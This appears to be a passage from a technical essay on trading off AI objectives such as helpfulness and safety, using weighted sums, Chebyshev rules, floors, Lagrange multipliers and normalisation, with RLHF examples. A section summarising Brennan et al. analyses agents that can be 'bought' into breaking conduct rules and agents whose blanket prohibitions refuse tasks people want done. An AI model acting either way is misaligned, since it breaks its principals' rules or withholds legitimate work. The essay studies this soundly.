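The linear learner missed eight of the ten outcomes and still reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, so that number alone would hardly reveal the gap. More weightings wouldn't have helped. Shah and Jeewa made each later reward count for 10% less than the one before, which reduces the deepest treasure's value to 18.61 and its time penalty to 8.64. With this discounting, the nearest treasure scores highest at four of the 11 weightings and the deepest at the other seven.

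The Chebyshev result is more surprising, because the rule can select outcomes in a dent, yet its learner found only one more outcome than the linear learner. Something other than the geometry therefore limited it. The two learners were also compared on Four-Room, a larger task with three objectives and 64 weightings, where the shape of the front is unknown. The linear learner found 12 outcomes and the Chebyshev learner found 9, according to the table of results (the text gives 14 and 11). A rule that can reach more outcomes in theory may thus find fewer in practice. Pareto Q-learning could not handle a task of this size.

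Deep Sea Treasure also can't be used to estimate how common dents are, because the dents in its front result only from where its inventors put the treasures and what values they gave them. Abels and colleagues redesigned the map so that weights could select every treasure. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) found that, in a version with three objectives, 9 of the 25 Pareto-optimal outcomes lay inside the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the outcomes, so no weights would select them.

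*SURF* (2026) removes the dent in the front without moving any treasure. It lets the submarine randomise and adds a term to each objective that makes it strongly curved as a function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The problem is then convex, so weights can reach the whole front. This is a good solution if randomised policies and slightly altered objectives are acceptable.

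### Models too small for all their tasks

Dents in the front can also arise because a model lacks the capacity to do everything well. In multi-task learning, one model learns several tasks, usually by minimising a weighted sum of its errors on them. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied when the weights can reach the whole front.

They analysed a two-layer linear model. The shared layer compresses the input into q numbers, and each of the k tasks has its own final layer that makes a prediction from them. If q is at least k, every task can achieve its best result at the same time, so the front is a single point and any weights reach it. If q is smaller than k, the shared layer may be too small for every task to achieve its best result, and improving one task can make another worse.

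The tasks compete most when q = 1 and they must all share one number. Hu and colleagues proved that the feasible set then consists of 2ᵏ⁻¹ curved surfaces. These surfaces can form a valley where they meet, and no choice of weights can select a Pareto-optimal outcome at the bottom of it.

For example, suppose there are three tasks whose ideal predictions have a pairwise correlation of −0.2. Let a task's score be the share of its best attainable fit that the model achieves. The formula for the surfaces gives a Pareto-optimal outcome in which each task scores 36%. It also gives three lopsided outcomes, where two tasks score 60% and the third scores zero. Each task averages 40% across these three outcomes. By the same argument about averages that rules out C, at least one lopsided outcome therefore has a higher weighted score than the balanced one, whatever the weights.

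Hu and colleagues also found conditions under which weights can reach the whole front. When q = 1, they can if and, under mild technical assumptions, only if one can flip the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. Flipping a sign does no harm, because the task's final layer can flip it back. This is always possible with two tasks but never with three that are all negatively correlated with each other, because any choice of flips leaves at least one pair negatively correlated. A similar condition, on the inverse of the matrix of similarities between tasks, applies when q = k − 1. If the ideal predictions are random, the probability that the condition for q = 1 holds falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

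They tested this on data from a robot, using a model with q = 1 to predict three torques that violate the condition. They trained it with 100,000 random weightings, and the results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where the model does well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. Two specialised optimisers, which adjust the balance between tasks during training, found balanced outcomes in the middle. The proofs cover only linear models with shared inputs and only the two extreme values of q. As a remedy, they suggest choosing at random between two trained models, which makes the feasible set convex.

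A year earlier, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, by Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained large neural networks to translate from English into two languages at once, such as French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which amounts to changing the weights. None of the specialised optimisers they tried did better than the trade-off curve from this sweep. In most runs the optimisers' task weights barely changed during training, so in effect they worked like fixed weights.

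In Xin and colleagues' tests with French and Romanian, one weighting (about 0.3 and 0.7) gave the best results on new text in both languages, and no specialised optimiser found an equally good model. Using the extra computing power for a larger model instead improved results in both languages they tested this on. They suspect that many reported gains from specialised optimisers come from poorly tuned comparisons. Changing the small set of learning rates they tried affected the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed.

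The two findings are compatible. Xin and colleagues showed that several other methods found nothing beyond the curve that weights trace, but not that nothing exists beyond it. Their theoretical argument assumed convexity, so, as Hu and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain results from neural networks. But the translation experiments used two tasks at a time, and with two tasks the condition in the linear theory always holds. If anything similar is true of large networks, a sweep over the weights should have worked. According to the theory, weights can miss balanced outcomes when there are three or more conflicting tasks and the model is too small for them, so a designer has more reason to worry in that case than when training a large model on two tasks.

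### Objectives with different time horizons

Fixed weights can also fail because the objectives discount future rewards differently. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, so with a factor of 0.9 it counts for 90% as much. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about having fun now. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up its total for each objective:

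| Plan | Play | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. The agent therefore always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

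Changing the weights doesn't help if the designer has to combine the two objectives into one Markovian reward with one discount factor. Every day looks the same, so each action has the same reward every day. The best plan is therefore to always play or always work, depending on which action has the higher reward under the chosen weights. If the rewards are equal, the agent is indifferent between all plans.

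Unlike with C, a lottery between these two policies can't replace playing once and then working. Tossing a coin, whether once or every day, gives half of each total, (0.5, 1.5), rather than (0.5, 2.7). The outcome (0.5, 2.7) has the highest sum in the table at equal weights, so it isn't in a dent. The agent misses it because it can't remember whether it has already played.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. The theorem assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty and are consistent over time, meaning that they rank tomorrow's options the same way today and tomorrow. It also assumes that two prospects that are equally good on every objective are equally good overall. Under these conditions, the combined value must be a weighted sum with fixed weights, and every objective with a non-zero weight must have the same discount factor as the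 combination. Objectives with different discount factors therefore can't all have non-zero weights. If all the factors are equal, fixed weights work, and the usual practice of adding up rewards step by step is sound.

Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Always working is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while one more day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work. The agent needs to track only one extra number per objective.

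The drawback of this solution is that the first day's preferences determine the choices on all later days. That seems fine for a procrastinator but less so for a system that serves several generations of people. Pitis therefore also proposes letting the influence of earlier preferences fade gradually, which makes choices somewhat less consistent over time.

### Is one reward enough?

These results are relevant to the dispute over whether a single number can represent everything we want from an AI system. In "Reward is Enough", Silver and colleagues argue that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a single reward. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and think a method that maximises one general reward would solve those cases too.

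Vamplew and colleagues reply that a method for any number of objectives is more general, since it includes the case of a single objective. They also think separate objectives for safety, laws or social norms would reduce the risk that an agent pursues one simple objective, such as collecting pebbles, and neglects everything else. Weights that select the best compromise between such objectives can be hard to find even when they exist. In their work on avoiding side effects, tuning an agent to behave safely was much harder and slower with a single reward than with several for some problems.

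The critics are right about weighted sums, since the geometry means that no weights select C. But a single reward can still produce C if it gives 1 for choosing C and 0 for anything else. More generally, any deterministic policy in a Markov decision process is optimal for a reward that gives 1 whenever the system does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. The work-and-play agent could be rewarded in the same way if its state included a record of whether it had played before. However, a designer must already know which policy they want in order to write such a reward, so the reward doesn't help them choose it.

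No single reward given run by run can rank a lottery between two policies strictly above both of them, because the lottery's expected reward is an average of theirs. But if a designer wants the most helpfulness consistent with an average safety score of 6, the best choice is the lottery with outcome (6.4, 6), which is better than either B or D alone. An agent that keeps the objectives separate can express this ranking by applying the safety requirement to the averages. The critics are right about this case too, though it arises only when the designer cares about averages and is willing to choose between policies at random.

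The critics' remaining arguments are practical. A rule such as a safety threshold can often be turned into a single reward, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that the agent may then receive no reward until the end of a task, which slows learning. If outcomes are uncertain, the agent also has to keep track of its score on each objective so far. And if people's priorities change, an agent trained on one combined reward has to learn again, while one that has learned about the objectives separately may already have a suitable policy, though learning this way takes more computing. These arguments seem reasonable, but how much they matter depends on the task.

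## Using thresholds, constraints and other rules instead of a plain weighted sum

No weighted sum selects C, but several other rules can. The designer must supply different information for each, such as an ideal outcome, a minimum score or an order of priority. The rules also differ in how hard they make training and in how they behave when circumstances change after the designer has set them.

### Distance from an ideal outcome

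The weighted Chebyshev rule starts from an ideal point, which combines the best available score on each objective. In the four-policy example, this is (10, 10), which no policy reaches. For each policy, the designer multiplies the shortfall from the ideal on each objective by that objective's weight and keeps only the larger of the two results. The policy for which this number is smallest wins. With weights of 4 on helpfulness and 5 on safety, the winner is C:

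| Policy | Shortfalls | Weighted shortfalls | Larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 0 and 10 | 0 and 50 | 50 |
| B (8, 5) | 2 and 5 | 8 and 25 | 25 |
| C (5, 6) | 5 and 4 | 20 and 20 | **20** |
| D (0, 10) | 10 and 0 | 40 and 0 | 40 |

C's shortfalls are 5 and 4, so weights of 4 and 5 make both weighted shortfalls 20. To get below 20 on both, a policy would need a smaller shortfall than C on each objective. It would then dominate C, and no policy does. Setting the weights in inverse proportion to the shortfalls works for any Pareto-optimal outcome. Qiu and colleagues put the ideal point slightly above the best scores so that no shortfall is zero and the method also covers outcomes like A.

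If the system may randomise, Chebyshev weights can also select a single point on an edge, which linear weights can't do. Weights of 10 and 9 select (6.4, 6), where both weighted shortfalls are 36. Slightly different weights select a slightly different mixture of B and D.

The rule's weakness is that it ignores every shortfall except the largest. Suppose a fifth policy scored (5, 5.6), so that C dominated it. With weights of 9 and 10, C and the fifth policy would both have a largest weighted shortfall of 45, from helpfulness, so the rule would rank them equally. Qiu and colleagues prove that a unique winner is always Pareto-optimal, but tied winners may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. They recommend a smooth version of the rule, in which the smaller shortfalls also count a little.

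*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) explains that the weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule are two ends of one family of rules. These rules raise each weighted shortfall to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. At p = 1 this ranks policies as a weighted sum does, and as p grows it approaches the Chebyshev rule. With weights of 4 and 5, B wins at p = 1 and p = 2, and C wins from p = 3 upwards, so a designer can reach this dent without using the Chebyshev rule itself.

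In practice, the designer rarely knows the ideal point. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems about allocating resources, found that the smooth Chebyshev rule gave the most robust results on fronts with deep dents. *GraphAllocBench* had to estimate the ideal point from the best scores so far and update it during training. When the ideal point moves, the same weights can select a different outcome. A learner that has not yet discovered D would put the ideal at (10, 6). With weights of 4 and 5, B would then win with 8, against 20 for C.

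### Products, priorities and floors

The weighted geometric mean multiplies scores instead of adding them. If v is the weight on helpfulness, a policy with helpfulness h and safety s gets hᵛ × s¹⁻ᵛ. A and D get zero when both weights are positive, because each scores zero on one objective. C scores higher than B when v is below about 0.28. At v = 0.25, C gets 5.73 and B gets 5.62.

This rule can reach outcomes in some dents but not all. If the available outcomes were (10, 2), (2, 10) and (4, 4), all three would be Pareto-optimal, but the rule would never select (4, 4). This is because the geometric mean ranks policies in the same order as a weighted sum of the logarithms of their scores, and (4, 4) still lies in a dent when the logarithms are plotted. A convex feasible set has no dents, so the rule doesn't miss outcomes in this way. With randomisation, v = 0.4 selects exactly (6.4, 6).

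*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used a product of this kind in part of GPT-5's safety training. For each response to a safety-related prompt, one model grades helpfulness and another grades safety, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two grades. A severe violation gets a safety grade of zero, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A refusal that offers good alternatives can still get a high reward, because the helpfulness grade also counts indirect help.

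The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness within safety constraints, but multiplying the two scores still lets higher helpfulness make up for lower safety. A fully helpful response with a borderline safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.4 earns 0.4. Yuan and colleagues tested two models that differed only in their safety training on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. The new training made answers safer on dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept safety about the same on other prompts. But the other model had learned to refuse or comply, so the experiment doesn't show whether a product works better than a weighted sum of the same two scores.

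A lexicographic order ranks the objectives by importance and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. It selects D if safety comes first and A if helpfulness comes first, but ordinary weights can also select either of these. Exact ties are rare in most real problems, so the lower objectives hardly ever matter.

A threshold makes the order less extreme. If the designer counts all safety scores of 6 or more as equally good, C and D tie on safety and C wins on helpfulness.

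A constraint works in nearly the same way. The designer sets a floor for every objective except one and maximises the remaining one. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) lists this approach, called the ε-constraint method, among the remedies for the dents that weighted sums miss, but notes that such remedies need more tuning. The designer can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome by setting the floors at that outcome's own scores, since any policy that met them and did better on the remaining objective would dominate it. A constraint differs from a thresholded order when no policy can meet the floor. If the designer demands a safety score of 11, the thresholded order still selects D, while the constrained problem has no solution.

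The next table shows the settings at which each rule selects each policy, without randomisation. For the first three rules, the setting is the share of the total weight on helpfulness.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | above 0.71 | 0.38 to 0.71 | never | below 0.38 |
| Weighted Chebyshev | above 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.29 to 0.50 | below 0.29 |
| Weighted geometric mean | only at 1 | 0.28 to 1 | 0 to 0.28 | only at 0 |
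| Safety first, then helpfulness | never | never | never | always |
| Floor on safety | 0 | above 0, up to 5 | above 5, up to 6 | above 6, up to 10 |

### What non-linear rules cost

As Luo and Pappas note, a non-linear rule breaks the additivity that the Bellman equation requires. The best next action may depend on the rewards the system has already earned. For example, if the rule multiplies total helpfulness by total safety, a system that has been very helpful and not at all safe should work on safety next, while a system in the same situation with the opposite history should work on helpfulness. A designer can restore the Bellman equation by adding the running totals to the system's description of its situation, but this makes the learning problem larger.

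The designer also has to decide whether the rule applies to the average outcome or to each run. For the Chebyshev rule with weights of 4 and 5, the best mixture follows B with probability 0.70 and D otherwise. Its average outcome is (5.61, 6.49), with a largest weighted shortfall of 17.5, which is better than C's 20. But each run has a largest weighted shortfall of either 25 (B) or 40 (D), which averages 29.5, so C is better if the rule applies to each run.

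OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores for each response, and training then maximises the average of these products. Training can therefore favour a response that risks a zero for a severe violation over one that is certain to be safe. Suppose a detailed answer is fully helpful, and the safety grader gives it 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. Its expected reward is 0.7, which is higher than the 0.6 earned by a certainly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6.

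Rules that apply to averages are easier to handle. Luo and Pappas prove that if an improvement on any objective is always an improvement under the rule, the rule's best policy is Pareto-optimal and mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. For the Chebyshev rule, Qiu and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly updates the policy, shifts weight towards the objective with the largest shortfall, and re-estimates the best score on each objective. The number of trial runs it needs grows with the inverse square of the error the designer will accept. The algorithm requires randomised policies, and Qiu and colleagues leave the deterministic case open.

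### The price inside a constraint

Suppose a designer wants as much helpfulness as possible with a safety score of at least 6. Without randomisation, the best choice is C. If randomisation is allowed and the minimum applies to the average safety score, the best choice is the mixture of B and D at (6.4, 6).

The standard way to solve such a problem turns the constraint back into a price. The designer picks a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

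helpfulness + λ × (safety − 6).

At λ = 1.6, B and D both score 6.4, C scores 5 and A scores 0.4. The multiplier is the trade-off rate along the edge between B and D, where the system gives up 8 points of helpfulness to gain 5 of safety. It is also the ratio of the weights at w = 5/13, and the rate at which helpfulness falls as the safety floor rises. Raising the floor from 6 to 6.1 changes the best outcome to (6.24, 6.1), lowering helpfulness by 0.16, or 1.6 points per point of safety.

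So a binding constraint implies a ratio of weights, even if the designer set a floor to avoid choosing how much helpfulness to give up for safety. That ratio is worth checking, because if the multiplier came out at 100, a slightly lower floor would increase helpfulness a lot, and the designer might want to reconsider.

The ratio does not determine the floor, though. With randomisation, the multiplier is 1.6 for every floor between 5 and 10, and 0.4 for every floor between 0 and 5. At a floor of exactly 5, the best outcome is B, and any multiplier from 0.4 to 1.6 works. Without randomisation, no multiplier produces C, because maximising with a multiplier is the same as maximising a weighted sum.

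Since designers don't know the right multiplier in advance, algorithms usually adjust it during training, raising λ when safety is below the floor and lowering it when safety is above. In the example, suppose λ starts at zero and changes each round by a tenth of the gap between the floor and the safety score. The first round selects A, which is 6 points below the floor, so λ rises to 0.6. B now wins and is 1 point below the floor, so λ rises by 0.1 per round until it passes 1.6. Then D wins, 4 points above the floor, and λ drops by 0.4. From then on, the process repeats a cycle of four rounds of B and one round of D. The average over each cycle is (6.4, 6), which is the right answer.

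But no single round gives that answer. A designer who stops the process and keeps the latest policy gets either B, which misses the floor, or D, which helps nobody. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem is general. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each region solves the problem, but no fixed weights on the three regions can ensure that the agent learns to do this. If the weights are all equal, for example, every policy earns the same total, so the reward does not favour the right one.

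Their solution is to train the agent to act at every value of the multiplier λ, then keep adjusting λ while the agent works. They prove that the agent then meets every floor in the long run with probability 1, and that its reward comes as close to the best achievable as the designer likes if the adjustments are small enough. This guarantee covers long-run averages, so it suits a patrol robot better than a chatbot, which could meet its floors on average and still be useless to every fifth user.

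*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* addresses the same difficulty for a rule that maximises the lowest score. Its example has three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The best policy mixes the first two equally and averages 1.5 on each objective. The method finds the matching weights, which are equal, but under those weights the first action alone has the same weighted sum as the mixture, even though it scores 0 on the second objective. A small bonus for randomness in the agent's choices breaks the tie in favour of the equal mixture.

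### Prices and floors when the stakes change

If a designer can translate a floor into a price and back, it may seem not to matter which one they use. It matters once something changes. At w = 0.5, the weighted sum selects B. Suppose every helpfulness score then triples, perhaps because the system now serves three times as many people:

| Policy | Old scores | Old sum | New scores | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
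| A | (10, 0) | 5.0 | (30, 0) | **15.0** |
| B | (8, 5) | **6.5** | (24, 5) | 14.5 |
| C | (5, 6) | 5.5 | (15, 6) | 10.5 |
| D | (0, 10) | 5.0 | (0, 10) | 5.0 |

A now wins, and safety falls from 5 to zero, although nobody changed the weights. A designer who had set a safety floor of 5 would still get B. (So would one who used the geometric mean, since tripling one score multiplies every policy's result by the same factor.)

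Floors have the opposite weakness. Suppose the world becomes more dangerous and every safety score halves. At w = 0.5, the weighted sum still selects B, now at (8, 2.5). With a floor of 5, only D qualifies, at (0, 5), so the system gives up all its helpfulness to meet the floor. The weighted sum fixes how much each point of safety is worth and lets the level of safety vary, while a floor holds the minimum level fixed no matter how much helpfulness is lost.

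Whether a floor or a weighted sum is better depends on what the designer knows. If helpfulness really has become three times as valuable and the weights reflect a considered exchange rate, switching to A could be right, and a floor that prevents the switch would be a mistake. But designers often have a clearer idea of the minimum safety they can accept than of how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. For them, a floor is the safer choice, particularly if the helpfulness score could rise without a real gain in helpfulness.

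A fixed penalty for missing the floor lies between the two. If the designer subtracts k points for each point of safety below 6, C wins without randomisation for any k above 3, because B then gets less than 5. If helpfulness triples, k has to be above 9. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves more generally that every optimal policy satisfies the constraints when the penalty is above some finite size, which depends on how much reward is at stake. With an infinite penalty, the best policy has zero probability of breaking a constraint.

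Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, prove a theorem about an agent that chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, such as sending a confidential document or withholding it. The task stakes measure how strongly the task favours sending it, and the conduct stakes measure how strongly the rule favours withholding it. The agent gives each a fixed weight and chooses partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the difference between the weighted stakes. If the weight on the task is above zero, the probability of breaking the rule rises with the task stakes and approaches 1, however high the conduct stakes are. Brennan and colleagues say that such an agent can be "bought". If the weight on the task is zero, the agent can't be bought, but it completes the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

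They also calculated the size of this drawback in a simulated environment with 144 situations. People never reward breaking the rule in 60 of them. They chose the two weights that best fitted people's judgments. At conduct stakes of 2.5, where people never reward breaking the rule, the agent still breaks it more than half the time once the task stakes exceed 3.4.

This part of the theorem holds for any choice rule that moves continuously from 0 to 1 as the difference between the weighted stakes grows, but it assumes that the task stakes can rise without limit while the conduct stakes stay fixed. If a designer can cap the stakes, a large enough weight on conduct keeps violations rare.

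The rest of their analysis makes stronger assumptions. Copies of the agent all face the same situation, and people reward either the task or the conduct. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear. Situations and rewards are independent from one generation to the next, and there are so many copies that chance doesn't affect how they divide between the two actions. Under these assumptions, the copies multiply fastest in the long run if the share that completes the task equals the share of cases in which people reward it. No fixed weights achieve this when some rules are absolute and others allow trade-offs. An agent that learns from experience how often people reward each action can achieve it, and larger offers don't change its choice because it ignores the size of the stakes.

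Brennan and colleagues find that a prohibition is ideal if people never want the task done in some situation, but they do not conclude that designers should prohibit everything that looks dangerous. Over 139 encounters with such a situation, a prohibition produces no violations, while a learning agent with no initial leaning commits an average of 4.5 per monitored copy. But if people want the task done 5% of the time, the prohibition eliminates every copy after an average of 20 encounters. A very strong initial leaning against the task is almost as bad. With that leaning, a deployment of 100 copies has a 0.001 probability of surviving 139 encounters, compared with 0.92 for an agent with no leaning.

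The all-or-nothing rule usually overstates the consequences of mistakes, since few companies scrap a product because it wrongly refused one request. Brennan and colleagues show that if copies that refuse can survive, always refusing may be best even when people occasionally want the task done. Still, a mistaken prohibition does some harm under any assumptions, and a system that never tries the forbidden action gives its designer little evidence of the mistake. They advise prohibiting specific actions where the rule is well established and a violation would be very harmful, and letting the system learn elsewhere, which seems sensible.

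### Training language models under constraints

Language model developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced a constrained version called Safe RLHF. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One model learns to predict helpfulness, another learns a cost that measures harm, and training maximises predicted helpfulness while limiting the cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the mathematics, which is the same as in the four-policy example. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the excess cost and adjusts λ along the way.

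Safe RLHF limits the expected cost over all prompts and responses, so a model can meet the limit despite a few very harmful responses if many others are harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later variants. One requires the model to meet the limit with high probability, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method does not change the trained model and applies the trade-off while the model generates its answer.

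Other work tries to make training use less memory or run more steadily. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains directly on people's comparisons, which avoids holding three large models in memory. Swings like those between B and D in the earlier example can also occur here, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) tries to damp them by basing each update of the policy and the multiplier on a prediction of the next one.

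Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state constraints as rates of behaviour, such as "leave the road in at most 1% of drives", which are easier to understand than limits on an abstract cost. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's route, with targets of 99% each for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The table gives results on the easier of two sets of test scenes. The overall score combines these three rates with progress, comfort and other measures.

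| Training | No collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights tuned by hand | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.623 |
| Zero reward for any violation | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.612 |
| Constraints with adjusted multipliers | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |

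The constraints helped, although the model missed all three targets, and the rates fell to between 83% and 90% on the harder scenes. Giving zero reward for any violation left the model with a lower overall score than it had before. Girgis and colleagues suggest that the model learns too little when one violation removes the whole reward. The fixed weights also did badly, but the table covers only two choices of them, so others might have done as well as the constraints.

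They also found that rescaling rewards during training can interfere with the multipliers. Their method samples several responses to each prompt and standardises the rewards within that group. When they combined the rewards first and standardised the total, changing one multiplier altered the influence of all the others. At one point the drivable-area constraint had nearly all the weight, yet compliance stayed below its target while progress along the route kept improving. Standardising each objective separately before applying the multipliers solved this, but the multipliers then no longer express trade-offs in the original units.

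In a second experiment, on school mathematics problems, the main objective was to keep answers short, with a minimum level of correctness as a constraint. The largest model got 88.7% of answers right, using 257 tokens (pieces of text) on average. A rival method without constraints shortened answers to 127 tokens, but only 76.8% were right. The constraint stopped the model from sacrificing correctness for brevity.

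All these methods have trouble with floors that no policy can meet. The guarantee from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that some policy exceeds every floor by some margin. If the floor on safety is 11, no policy reaches it, so λ grows without limit and the system ends up at D, with helpfulness ignored. If the designer demands at least 7 on both objectives, which no mixture achieves, both multipliers keep growing. The compromise then depends on how fast each one grows, which in turn depends on step sizes that an engineer may have chosen for technical reasons. If a multiplier keeps rising, whoever set the floors should therefore look at them again.

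Measurement errors affect floors and weighted sums differently. Suppose the safety grader rates every policy 1 point too high. A weighted sum still ranks the policies the same way, because they all gain the same amount. But B, whose true safety is 5, now scores 6 and passes a floor of 6. The high-confidence variant of Safe RLHF guards against an unlucky sample of responses, but its guarantee concerns harm as the cost model measures it, so it doesn't cover any kind of harm the cost model misses.

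A policy can also break a constraint before training ends. In the four-policy example, the adjusted multiplier began by selecting A, which has a safety score of zero. This is harmless in a simulation but not if the half-trained system is talking to real people. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training to satisfy the constraints. It uses a log barrier, which adds the logarithm of the safety margin to the objective. This pushes the policy away from the limit with a strength proportional to one over the margin, so misreading a margin of 0.1 as 0.05 doubles the push. People's noisy yes-or-no judgments can cause such errors, and the method is most sensitive to them when the system is closest to breaking the constraint. A designer can reduce the risk by setting the safety floor somewhat above the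 level needed, though this makes the system somewhat less helpful.

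## Putting the objectives on comparable scales

A designer who sets a safety floor of 6 has to specify its scale. If safety is later scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the floor has to become 60. A safety weight of 0.5 also has to be adjusted, but this is easy to overlook because the weight isn't written as a score on that scale.

### Why a weight needs a unit

In the four-policy example, B wins at equal weights. With safety on the finer scale, B scores (8, 50) and D scores (0, 100). The equal-weight sums are then 5 for A, 29 for B, 32.5 for C and 50 for D, so D wins even though no policy behaves differently. For B to win again, the designer has to set w between about 0.86 and 0.96. Setting w to 10/11, or about 0.91, restores the original trade-off rate.

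The distortion can be much larger when the objectives are measured in their natural units. An investor might want to reduce both the variance of a portfolio's return, which is around 0.01, and its trading costs, which are around 10,000 dollars. With equal weights, the variance contributes almost nothing to the sum. The two terms are similar in size only if the weight on variance is about a million times the weight on costs.

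A weight therefore both converts units and reflects how much the designer cares about an objective, and the number alone doesn't show how much is due to each. On the finer safety scale, for example, a weight of 0.91 on helpfulness reflects the same preference as equal weights did before, although it looks like a strong preference for helpfulness. Even a designer who knows the units needs to know the shape of the Pareto front to predict the outcome.

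Changing the size of an objective's unit can change which outcome a weighted sum selects, but moving its zero cannot. The opposite is true of a weighted geometric mean. With a weight of 0.25 on helpfulness, adding 10 to every safety score in the original example changes the outcome it selects from C to B.

### Three ways to set the scale

Normalisation usually means dividing each objective by some number before weighting it. If the designer divides helpfulness by k₁ and safety by k₂, one point of helpfulness is worth

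w/(1 − w) × k₂/k₁

points of safety. The choice of divisors is thus part of the choice of trade-off rate. Each common method makes its own assumption about which differences are comparable.

| Method | Divides each score by | What equal weights treat as equally valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference points | the gap between two levels described in advance | moving from the lower level to the upper one |
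| Observed range | the gap between the worst and best available scores | moving from the worst available score to the best |
| Standard deviation | a measure of how far the available scores typically lie from their average | a difference of typical size between policies |

In the four-policy example, the three methods give nearly the same scaling. Both objectives range from 0 to 10, and the standard deviations are 3.77 for helpfulness and 3.56 for safety. Equal weights select B with any of the three methods.

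The range and the standard deviation can differ a lot when the objectives' scores are distributed differently. Suppose that, out of 100 policies, half score 0 on a yes-or-no objective and half score 1. On another objective, 98 score 0.5, one scores 0 and one scores 1. Both ranges are 1, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.07. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a point on the second objective count about seven times as much as a point on the first.

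Philosophers have studied this choice for cases of moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh the theories by their probability. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lies. If she gives both theories the same range, a single lie is as bad on the second theory as the worst case, ten billion lives of agony, is on the first. She must then tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even though a lie would save her family. The paper tentatively favours equalising the variance, which has the same effect as equalising the standard deviation, because this comes closest to giving each theory equal influence.

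The paper also considers the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. The objection seems even stronger for objectives such as safety and response speed. Nobody is wronged if response speed has little influence, so a designer needs some other reason for giving the objectives equal influence.

Both methods also exaggerate small differences. Suppose the policies keep their helpfulness scores, but their safety scores are now 9.90, 9.95, 9.96 and 10. The range of safety has shrunk to 0.1, but the normalised scores are the same as before. Equal weights therefore still select B, which gives up 2 points of helpfulness compared with A to gain 0.05 points of safety. With a fixed scale from 0 to 10, equal weights would select A by a wide margin.

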